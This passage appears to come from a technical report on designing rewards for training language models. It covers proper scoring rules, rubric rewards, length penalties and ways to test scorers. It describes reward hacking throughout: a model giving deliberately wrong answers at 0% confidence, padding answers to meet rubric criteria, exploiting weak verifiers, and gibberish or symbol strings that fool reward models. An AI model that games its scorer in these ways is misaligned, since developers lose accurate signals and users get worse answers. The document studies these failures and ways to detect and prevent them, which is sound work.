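A larger reward for correctness shrinks the problem, but no reward is large enough to remove it by itself. If a right answer earns 5 points, a deliberately wrong answer scores better on average only when the honest answer has less than about a 2% chance of being right. If reported confidence must be between 1% and 99%, however, the log score is bounded, and a reward of at least 4.6 points removes the problem.

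The Brier score never subtracts more than 1 point, which is exactly what RLCR adds for a right answer, so the confidence part can't safely be given more weight. If a designer doubles that weight, the expected reward becomes p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), and a deliberately wrong answer scores higher whenever the model is less than 50% sure. A bounded scoring rule therefore makes a safe weighting possible, but the designer still has to choose one.

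Even with the right weights, RLCR adds little reward for improvement on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 1% to 5% adds 0.04 to the expected reward under plain right-or-wrong scoring but only 0.0024 under RLCR.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these from two-thirds of the training questions so that the model would often have reason to doubt its answer. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

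| Reward in training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong, half a point for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54.0% | 0.35 |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
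| Correctness + log | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
| Brier only | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |

RLCR cut calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 while lowering accuracy by about one point. Its calibration error on unfamiliar datasets remained high, though less than half that of the model trained on right-or-wrong scoring. The improvement also varied between models. On HotpotQA, calibration error fell from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with Qwen3-8B.

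Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from asking the model to discuss its doubts. Adding such a discussion to the model trained on right-or-wrong scoring lowered its calibration error only to 0.34, while the RLCR model without one had an error of 0.09.

Giving the model half a point for abstaining did much less to improve calibration. For this test, the researchers told the model to answer every question and then state its confidence. An abstention reward teaches the model only whether its confidence is above or below a single threshold. Damani and colleagues add that a model may stop attempting difficult questions once it has learned to abstain on them.

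The last row of the table shows why calibration error alone isn't enough to judge a model. A model that is right 60% of the time and always says "60%" also has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. AUROC, a second measure, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was 0.50 after right-or-wrong training, no better than guessing, and 0.69 after RLCR.

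The log version did not collapse on HotpotQA, despite the incentive to be wrong on purpose, but it did on a small prediction task that the researchers built to expose the problem. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one, so it was rarely very sure. With the log version, it chose an invalid option with 0% confidence on nearly every question and had an accuracy of zero, while the Brier version reached 34.4%.

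Damani and colleagues think the outcome depends on the data and model size. The prompt probably mattered too, because it explicitly offered the invalid option with 0% confidence. On HotpotQA, the model would have had to come up with deliberately wrong answers on its own, and training takes longer to find such rare behavior.

### Five proper rules, five forecasters

All strictly proper rules have the same ideal report, so in theory it shouldn't matter which one a designer uses. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues tested this in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) by training GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes/no questions about news events. They varied the rule and kept the data, number of steps and other settings the same.

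Besides the log and Brier scores, they used the spherical score and two rules from the beta family. The spherical score divides the probability given to what happened by √(q² + (1 − q)²). The beta family lets the designer choose where to concentrate the weight w(q). Beta(2,8) puts most of it on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) puts most of it near 50%. The table gives results on 965 new questions, with Brier scores in their conventional form, where lower is better.

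| Rule in training | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | AUROC | Mean tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 | 663 |
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 | 790 |
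| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 | 2,692 |

Every rule improved on the starting model, and four of the five had similar Brier scores. Beta(8,8) did worst on both scores and on calibration. Its weights may explain this. An error at a report of 50% counts over 100,000 times as much as an equal error at 5%, so the rule barely rewards a model for distinguishing unlikely events from very unlikely ones, even though only 27% of the training events happened.

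The smaller differences in the table are unreliable because each row comes from a single training run. When the researchers trained three models with the log rule and three with the Brier rule, the log-trained models had a slightly better mean Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), reversing the order in the table. The three Brier-trained models ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a much wider spread than the 0.0005 gap between the two rules in the table.

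One difference did persist across the three runs. A statistical breakdown of the errors suggests that the Brier-trained models drew more relevant information from the news, while the log-trained models' forecasts had less bias and less random variation. Turtel and colleagues suggest that random variation matters less to someone who averages many forecasts than to someone who acts on a single one. Their evidence comes from one model and one kind of question, so it doesn't show that either rule is better in general.

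### How dividing by the spread undoes a proper rule

Turtel and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, which leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. They wanted to keep the scoring rule on its original scale, because the division makes the strength of an update depend on which forecasts are in the group.

For example, suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and half the forecasts in a group are 90% while the other half are 100%. The table shows the advantage of the 100% forecasts under the Brier score.

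| Outcome | Chance | Without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 90% | +0.005 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen | 10% | −0.095 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.005 | +0.8 |

Without the division, the rare large loss outweighs the frequent small gains, so training favors the honest 90%. The division makes the loss and the gains the same size, so training favors 100%, the forecast that is closer more often, just as it would under the linear score.

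This fits an earlier experiment by Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025). In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, they trained a model with 14 billion parameters on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, with the Brier score as the reward. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without it. Some outputs of the model trained without the division mixed languages or contained gibberish, so the researchers added separate penalties for these. Following this work, RLCR also left out the division.

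### Forecasts that change the outcome

Proper scoring rules assume that the report does not influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. The model could give the deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence because it controlled whether its answer was right, which was the event it was forecasting. A forecast about the outside world can have the same problem if people act on it.

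Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability q of a run on a bank. Readers respond by withdrawing money or leaving it there, and the probability of a run becomes

q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

The probability after publication equals the reported probability for three forecasts: 10%, 60% and 90%. The table also gives their expected Brier scores, where higher is again better.

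| Published forecast | Probability of a run afterwards | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | −0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | −0.054 |

The highest-scoring forecast is that a run is certain. This forecast is inaccurate, and publishing it makes a run far more likely than publishing a forecast of 10% would. The log score rules out complete certainty, but the highest-scoring forecast is still about 97%. Both rules give higher scores when the outcome is more predictable, and publishing an extreme forecast makes it so.

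Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every strictly proper rule. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring report is almost never exactly accurate. For yes/no questions, if a designer can limit how strongly the forecast affects the outcome, they can build a rule whose best-scoring report is as close to accurate as they want, but this is impossible with three or more outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate yes/no events, in a model that includes audits.

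Training on past events avoids the problem, because the forecasts can't affect the outcomes. Both forecasting experiments above did this. The problem would arise if a developer published a model's forecasts and then trained it on what happened next.

Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. If a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a major outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents an outbreak, then a forecast above 50% will be wrong. If an outbreak always follows without distancing, a lower forecast will be wrong too. Boeken and colleagues suggest forecasting the outcome separately for each possible response, in this case the chance of an outbreak with distancing and the chance without it. Both forecasts can be accurate, provided the published numbers affect the outbreak only through the government's decision.

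Ordinary proper rules still don't guarantee honesty here, because the government chooses only one response and the forecast for the other never gets a score. If one response's result is easier to predict, a forecaster could steer the government towards it by exaggerating the danger of the other.

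## Building a reward from a rubric

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, and a verifier, usually a language model, decides whether an answer meets each one. Designers use rubrics for questions that have no single right answer, such as requests for medical advice. The usual reward gives credit for wanted things that are present and for unwanted things that are absent:

reward = (weight of wanted criteria met + weight of unwanted criteria avoided) / total weight

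HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, has a slightly different formula. As *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains, each criterion has a value between −10 and 10 points. The score divides the points for the criteria met by the positive points alone, like the formula in the section on caps. If the wanted criteria are worth P points in all and the unwanted ones N, the two formulas are related by

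reward = (P × HealthBench score + N) / (P + N)

They therefore rank the answers to any one prompt identically, and GRPO computes the same advantages from both if it divides by the spread of the scores. HealthBench clips only the average over all conversations, so a single answer can score below zero and each further fault still lowers its score. A training reward should also let single answers score below zero.

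### A formula that behaves like recall

If a rubric lists only things to include, the reward is a weighted recall. Padding an answer can raise the score, even when the rubric also has a few criteria against faults. Suppose a rubric has nine presence criteria, which give credit for something the answer contains, and one absence criterion, which gives credit if the answer contains no false statements. All ten have the same weight. An answer that meets four presence criteria and has no false statements scores 0.5. If the model adds a paragraph that meets two more presence criteria but includes a false statement, it gains 0.2 and loses 0.1, so the score rises to 0.6.

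The absence criterion is also a yes/no question, so only the first false statement lowers the score. An answer that lists everything remotely relevant could meet all nine presence criteria, make twenty errors and still score 0.9. This is the prose version of the flood described in the section on omissions and false additions.

The model usually can't see the rubric while it is answering, which makes padding more attractive. It has to guess the criteria, so anything that might match one is worth adding. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prints a typical rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically written ones, for a question about the typical age range for nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in small children. A sentence saying that it mostly happens between the ages of 1 and 4, peaking at 2 to 3, would be enough for most parents, but it would meet only about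 four of the 16 criteria. Others require a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and two medical synonyms for the injury, each used at least twice. Two criteria favor a short, focused answer.

### More complete and less accurate

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model trains on rubrics like this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts, all with rubrics from RubricHub. In each subject, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as reference judges and were not used in training.

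In the medical run with the strong verifier, the reference judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
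| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. To find out why, the researchers had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 of the rubrics. Presence criteria held 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, close to the nine-to-one example. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Disclaimer criteria are probably the easiest to meet, because the same sentence about seeing a doctor fits almost any medical question. The share met for specific factual assertions, which carried about half the weight, rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

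The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training and found that those meeting more presence criteria were longer and contained more false claims. But the share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the number of presence criteria met. The added claims seem to have been about as accurate as the rest, so the answers contained more errors mainly because they made more claims. An absence criterion that checks for any false statement does little to discourage this. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, going from 10 claims to 40 lowers the chance of a flawless answer from 60% to 13%. In the ten-criterion rubric, that lowers the expected reward by 0.047, less than half of what meeting one more presence criterion adds.

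Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their evidence linking the decline to the structure of the rubrics is correlational. They did not train on rubrics with a different balance of criteria, and they ran each configuration only once. Their check on HealthBench doesn't show that rubric structure caused the decline either. Absence criteria hold 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench, and overall quality fell by only 0.24 there, which they describe as consistent with the more balanced rubrics. But the model had trained on the same RubricHub rubrics as before, and the quality ratings didn't use any rubric, so the balance of HealthBench's criteria can't explain the smaller fall. It may explain why judges with and without rubrics agreed more often.

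The rubric-free judges were instructed to score an answer that lists many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. This is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it means that their lower scores for long answers with mistakes don't show what they would have preferred without the instruction.

Training on rubrics doesn't always lead to padding, either. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), another project that trains health models on rubric rewards, the average answer shrank from 683 tokens to 364 with the project's own rubrics and to 425 with human-written ones. The paper warns that shorter answers can still contain other shortcuts.

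### Credit that the verifier should not have given

The strong verifier applied the rubrics fairly well, so the decline in the medical run can't be mainly due to its mistakes. With a weak verifier, mistakes become a serious problem of their own. Mahmoud and colleagues measure them with an exploitation rate, which they calculate every 25 training steps from criteria that the training verifier accepts now but rejected at the previous check:

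exploitation rate = weight of newly accepted criteria that all three reference judges reject / weight of all newly accepted criteria

If the verifier newly accepts criteria with a total weight of 20, and the reference judges unanimously reject criteria that account for 8 of that weight, the rate is 40%.

| Run | Verifier's agreement with the reference judges | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak verifier | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
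| Science, weak verifier | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, strong verifier | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong verifier | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise with the weak verifier was about the same size for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to small models.

The rate can rise even when no more errors are getting through, because the denominator also includes genuine gains. If the verifier wrongly accepts a weight of 4 in every interval while the genuine gains shrink from 6 to 2, the rate climbs from 40% to 67%. The stronger evidence is that the weak verifier's scores kept rising while the reference judges' scores levelled off. HealthBench scores followed the reference judges' scores. With the weak verifier, they rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. With the strong verifier, they reached 0.319 and stayed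 near that level.

Some of the 15–21% exploitation rate under the strong verifier may come from mistakes by the reference judges. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with human experts on a separate set of answers, the strong verifier agreed with the experts about as well as the reference judges did. Mahmoud and colleagues regard the exploitation rate as a lower bound because it counts only cases that all three reference judges reject, but three models can make the same mistake.

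The 53,447 wrongly accepted criteria fall into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer only implied or left unsupported, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. A designer can reduce the errors on multi-part criteria by splitting each criterion into single requirements, though this may add more presence criteria.

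### Checking a model against its own rubric-guided answers

Calculating the exploitation rate requires three expensive judges. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the model being trained. They put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it write ten answers to each test prompt. The same model then calculates how probable those answers are with the rubric and without it:

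gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

The gap is normally negative. If the averages are −0.8 and −0.5, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is 0.74 times as probable when the model can't see the rubric as when it can. As the gap approaches zero, the model writes much as it would if it could see the rubric.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the reference judges' scores, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped closing partway through training, at about the time the reference scores peaked, but the training reward showed no sign of a problem. The practical benefit was modest. In the medical runs with the weak verifier, stopping when the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13% of the best reference score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the highest training reward.

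The gap works because the model follows a rubric well when it can read one. In the medical runs, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the rubric in its instructions and 0.25 without it. Without the rubric, the model missed much of the score because it didn't know what the rubric required, and not knowing makes it rewarding to guess widely.

The measure can't detect a bad rubric because it compares the model with answers written to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until the end, even though the rubric-free judges preferred the original model.

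### Penalties and vetoes

The most direct remedy for padding with errors is to give absence criteria more weight. Another is a veto, which sets the score to zero if the answer contains a certain kind of error. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), any safety-critical error triggers the veto, and answers without one get their usual share of the points. The table applies both remedies to the ten-criterion rubric. The veto column gives the share of the nine presence criteria met, or zero if the answer contains a false statement.

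| Answer | Equal weights | Absence criterion weighs 3 | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise: meets 4, nothing false | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Padded: meets 6, one false statement | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Flood: meets 9, many false statements | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Empty | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |

Tripling the absence criterion's weight puts the concise answer ahead of the padded one, but the flood still scores highest. The weight would have to exceed 5 to prevent that. Deducting points for each false claim would penalize every error, not just the first, and make the reward more like an F-score, but the verifier would have to check every claim.

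The veto deters all the false statements in the table, but a model can still raise its expected score by adding a claim that might be false. Suppose a new claim has a 5% chance of being false and, independently, a chance p of meeting another presence criterion. With equal weights, adding it to the concise answer raises the expected score if p is above 5%. With the veto, p must exceed 4 × 0.05/0.95, or about 21%, where 4 is the number of criteria already met. This threshold rises as the answer meets more criteria, because a false claim would then forfeit more points.

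A veto also magnifies the verifier's errors. If a rubric has five veto criteria and the verifier wrongly reports a violation of each 5% of the time, 23% of faultless answers score zero. Like a strict gate, a veto provides no training signal when every answer in a group fails, so it seems best suited to a few serious faults that the verifier can detect reliably.

Both remedies work only for faults the designer has thought of. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier method, RIFL, that gives every rubric the same negative criteria against known failures. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it can be misleading, bloated or subtly false. They suggest targeted negative criteria as a next step but did not test them.

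### Rubrics that change during training

Evolving rubrics are meant for exploits that nobody foresaw. After some training, a person or a language model examines the outputs and adds or revises criteria to deal with new failures. Training then resumes on the new rubric. Shan and Shao describe one version, EvoLM, which forms pairs of better and worse answers from the model's own outputs. It then looks for criteria that lead a fixed judge to score the two further apart.

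Shan and Shao compare exploiting a rubric to overfitting. A rubric is one attempt to write down what a good answer needs, and a model trained on it for long enough learns its quirks. Revising the rubric removes some of them, but the survey warns of feedback loops, drifting criteria and dependence on the evaluator. If the same language model writes the criteria and judges the answers, it will probably miss the same faults in both roles. In *Chasing the Tail*, revising the rubric only delayed the decline in win rates. Revision also makes the training curve hard to interpret, because a higher score may reflect easier criteria.

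### How HealthBench adjusts for length

Length adjustment deals with padding whether or not the added text is false. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, began reporting HealthBench scores with such an adjustment, on the grounds that longer answers have more opportunities to meet positive criteria. On a scale from 0 to 100, the formula is

adjusted score = score − rate × (characters − 2,000) / 500

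OpenAI estimated the rates by running several of its models at different levels of verbosity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) uses the same rates, and *KMed-31B Technical Report* (November 2026) applies the formula to other developers' models. An answer shorter than 2,000 characters gets a bonus, so the table also shows what the formula adds for an empty answer.

| Version of HealthBench | Deduction per 500 extra characters | Bonus for an empty answer |
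|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 12.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 15.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 5.9 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 0.8 |

The adjustment can change a ranking considerably. In the KMed tests on HealthBench Hard, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored nearly the same before adjustment, 38.29 and 38.59, but 31.97 and 41.21 after it. On the main benchmark, GPT-5.1 Instant led GPT-5.3 Instant by 50.8 to 47.9 before adjustment, and both scored 49.6 after it.

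The formula removes most of the apparent progress of the model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained. Training raised the model's HealthBench score from 21.2 to 30.8 while its answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. At the standard rate, the adjusted scores would be 20.8 and 22.2, which reduces the gain from 9.6 points to 1.4. This estimate is rough because OpenAI fitted the rate to its own models.

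The formula would need to change before it could be used as a training reward. An empty answer that triggers no negative criteria would get 15.7 points on HealthBench Hard, not far below GPT-5.3 Instant's adjusted score of 20.2. On prompts that a model finds difficult, an empty answer could therefore score higher than an honest attempt. Deducting points for extra length but giving no bonus for brevity removes this exploit.

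The formula also subtracts the same number of points for useful and useless text of equal length. At the main benchmark's rate, a 100-character sentence loses 0.6 points. If each criterion is worth 10 points, adding the sentence raises the expected score when it has more than a 6% chance of meeting one, so the formula still rewards guessing. Cutting 100 characters from a true explanation raises the score by as much as deleting a 100-character false claim, so factual errors need a separate penalty.

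Developers have already begun to tailor answers to the length penalty. *MDIA* (2026), a medical system of several cooperating agents, averaged 4,383 characters per answer on HealthBench Professional. Its developers then added a target of 2,000 to 3,000 characters to its instructions, along with a list of things never to cut, such as drug doses and warning signs. The average fell to 2,789. This change aims at the score, but a length penalty is also supposed to encourage removing filler while keeping the medical content.

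### Leaving out criteria at random

Rubric Dropout addresses shortcuts that a model can learn because the same criteria earn credit at every step. For instance, a lenient judge may rate a model's answers "well-organized" on every prompt if they all start with a neat summary. At each training step, Yang and colleagues remove a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculate the reward from the rest. They use the same subset for all the answers to a prompt because GRPO compares those answers with one another.

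Before GRPO divides by the spread, dropout only rescales the average advantage. It also adds noise, most of all for an answer whose lead comes from a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads its group on a criterion with a weight of 4, and another leads on four criteria with a weight of 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average 2. But the first lead disappears in half the steps on average, and the second in only one step in 16. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method might work, not as an established explanation.

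They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to prompts from other datasets. These prompts came from HealthBench Hard for the medical runs and from ResearchQA, a set of research questions, for the science runs. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the 8B medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's average scores over steps 400 to 600, in percent.

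| Model | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout reduced the late decline but didn't stop it. The 8B science model lost 21.5 points between its peak and step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. The peaks were similar, at 67.5% and 69.8%. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would therefore have produced a better model than continuing either run to the end. Dropout is most useful when no stronger judge is available to find that peak.

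Dropping 60% of the criteria on the medical prompts gave 27.7%, slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* shifts weight towards criteria that distinguish the current answers, and a simplified version of its method scored 27.0%. Yang and colleagues suggest that this reweighting may concentrate training on the criteria the model is learning to exploit.

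Rubrics often state the same requirement more than once, which weakens dropout. If three criteria reward the same thing, dropping each with 50% probability removes that reward entirely only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a whole. In the reported comparisons, it beat ordinary dropout for every model size and subject, by 0.8 to 2.8 points.

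The largest of those gains, 2.8 points for the 4B medical model, compares only the later run of each method. This is the only case with two runs of each. Block Dropout scored 25.1 and 25.9, and ordinary dropout scored 26.2 and 23.1, so averaging the runs reduces the gain to about 0.9. Since two runs of ordinary dropout can differ by 3.1 points, most of the medical gains in the table could be chance. The 7-point gain for the 8B science model is less likely to be chance.

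The stronger judge in these experiments also graded with rubrics, so the results mainly concern shortcuts that fool a weak judge. They don't show whether dropout prevents padding that actually meets the criteria. The reasoning about noise suggests dropout would do little to prevent it, because a padded answer scores higher on many criteria at once and keeps most of its lead whichever ones are left out.

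## Testing a scoring rule before and during training

Running the actual scoring program on a few bad outputs would have exposed many of the flaws described so far. This test takes the least effort, so it should come first. An automated search for high-scoring nonsense should follow, and then a short training run whose outputs somebody reads. During the full run, a few simple measurements can show that an exploit has begun.

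### Scoring bad outputs on purpose

As with the answers about Jupiter's moons, every degenerate output should score below an honest answer. The honest answer used for this comparison should be mediocre, because exploits gain most on prompts where the model does badly.

Suppose a model has to answer a question by quoting from a 40-sentence document, and a complete answer contains four facts, each from a different sentence. A designer might start with this rule:

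weak score = ½ × (share of quotations found in the document) + ½ × (share of required facts in the answer)

The repaired rule accepts a quotation only if it appears in the document, has at most 50 words and contains a required fact. Precision is the share of quotations that the rule accepts, and recall is the share of required facts that appear in accepted quotations. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 0 if the rule accepts no quotations.

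| Output | Weak rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mediocre honest answer: three quotations, one of them inaccurate, with two facts | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| The whole document as one quotation | 1.00 | 0 |
| Every sentence as a separate quotation | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Only the first sentence, which contains one fact | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| The word "the" in quotation marks | 0.50 | 0 |

Three of the four degenerate outputs score higher than the honest answer under the weak rule, and none does under the repaired one. But this result depends on which honest answer is used. An honest attempt with one accurate quotation, one misquotation and one fact scores 0.38 under the weak rule, less than the output "the". Under the repaired rule it scores 0.33, less than quoting the first sentence. That second ranking is hard to call a flaw in the formula, because the first sentence contains as many facts and no misquotation.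 But a model could learn to quote the first sentence without reading the question, so the training set should include many questions that the first sentence doesn't answer.

A test like this would have caught a problem in τ-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle customers' requests under a company's rules. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. The scorer mainly checks the final state of the database. When the right response is to refuse a refund, an agent that never replies leaves the database in the correct state.

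If a language model judges the answers, the degenerate outputs should be scored by that judge with its real prompt. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) describes a test of automatic graders on answers unrelated to the question and on answers with shuffled words. Ratings fell but stayed well above zero.

### Which of a judge's mistakes a model will find

A judge may accept several kinds of worthless answer, and the kind it accepts most often isn't necessarily the one a model learns. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested judges that compare answers to mathematics problems with a reference answer. They submitted 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:", for 471 problems and recorded how often each judge accepted them. They also sampled 4,000 answers from the model before training to see how often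 it produced each kind. Multiplying the two rates gives what they call exposure, the expected number of undeserved rewards per training step:

exposure = outputs per step × share of outputs with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

With 256 outputs per step, a pattern that makes up 2% of outputs and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A pattern that makes up 0.5% of outputs and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of 1.2, although it is more likely to fool the judge.

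The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO in 36 main runs, and exploits took hold in 12. In all 12, the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, but in only 6 was it also the one with the highest acceptance rate. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the model would exploit it. One judge was right 97.9% of the time but accepted "{" on 63% of problems, and the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model this judge started from was right 93.3% of the time and accepted "{" on 13% of problems, and it was exploited in only one of its three runs.

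No exploit took hold on easy problems, where an undeserved pass gets a smaller advantage. A test that uses only easy problems could therefore miss exploits that would take hold on harder ones.

The untrained model produced the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples that included them. Without this fine-tuning, no exploit appeared within 300 steps. Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, the model later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more often, so fixing the first exploit may not be enough.

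### Searching for high-scoring nonsense

A program can also search for bad outputs that nobody thought to put in the fixed set. In *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, Mu and Lim (2022) did this for three measures of news summaries: ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore, which compares neural representations of words instead of the words themselves.

To fool ROUGE, they trained a network to predict which words of an article would appear in the reference summary, then joined those words in short runs taken from the article, producing strings of broken sentences. BERTScore was even easier to fool, because a single full stop scored about 0.89 on average, slightly above the best summarizer in their comparison. They then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, to find a long string of symbols that also scored well. Their final attack put the symbols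 before the broken sentences.

| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score of six real summarizers | 46.67 | 22.15 | 43.54 | 41.2 | 88.85 |
| Symbols and broken sentences | 48.18 | 19.84 | 45.35 | 40.6 | 87.80 |

The combination works because ROUGE ignores the symbols, while BERTScore uses only the first 512 tokens, which are all symbols. Using several measures therefore gives little protection if a different part of the output can score well on each one. A check for long strings of symbols would stop this attack, as Mu and Lim point out, but broken sentences are harder to filter. A measure based on grammar correction separated the attack from all six summarizers, but one that compared grammatical structure with the reference scored it higher than two of them.

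Search also defeats much newer scorers. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked the reward model ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They used GRPO to train a language model to maximize the reward model's scores. Before scoring, they swapped each token for another according to a fixed table, so the search could go beyond readable text. With one table, the gibberish scored 43.78 on average, compared with 17.48 for GPT-5's answers, and all 800 outputs outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Random tokens scored −3.42, so a designer who tested only random gibberish would have concluded that the reward model was safe.

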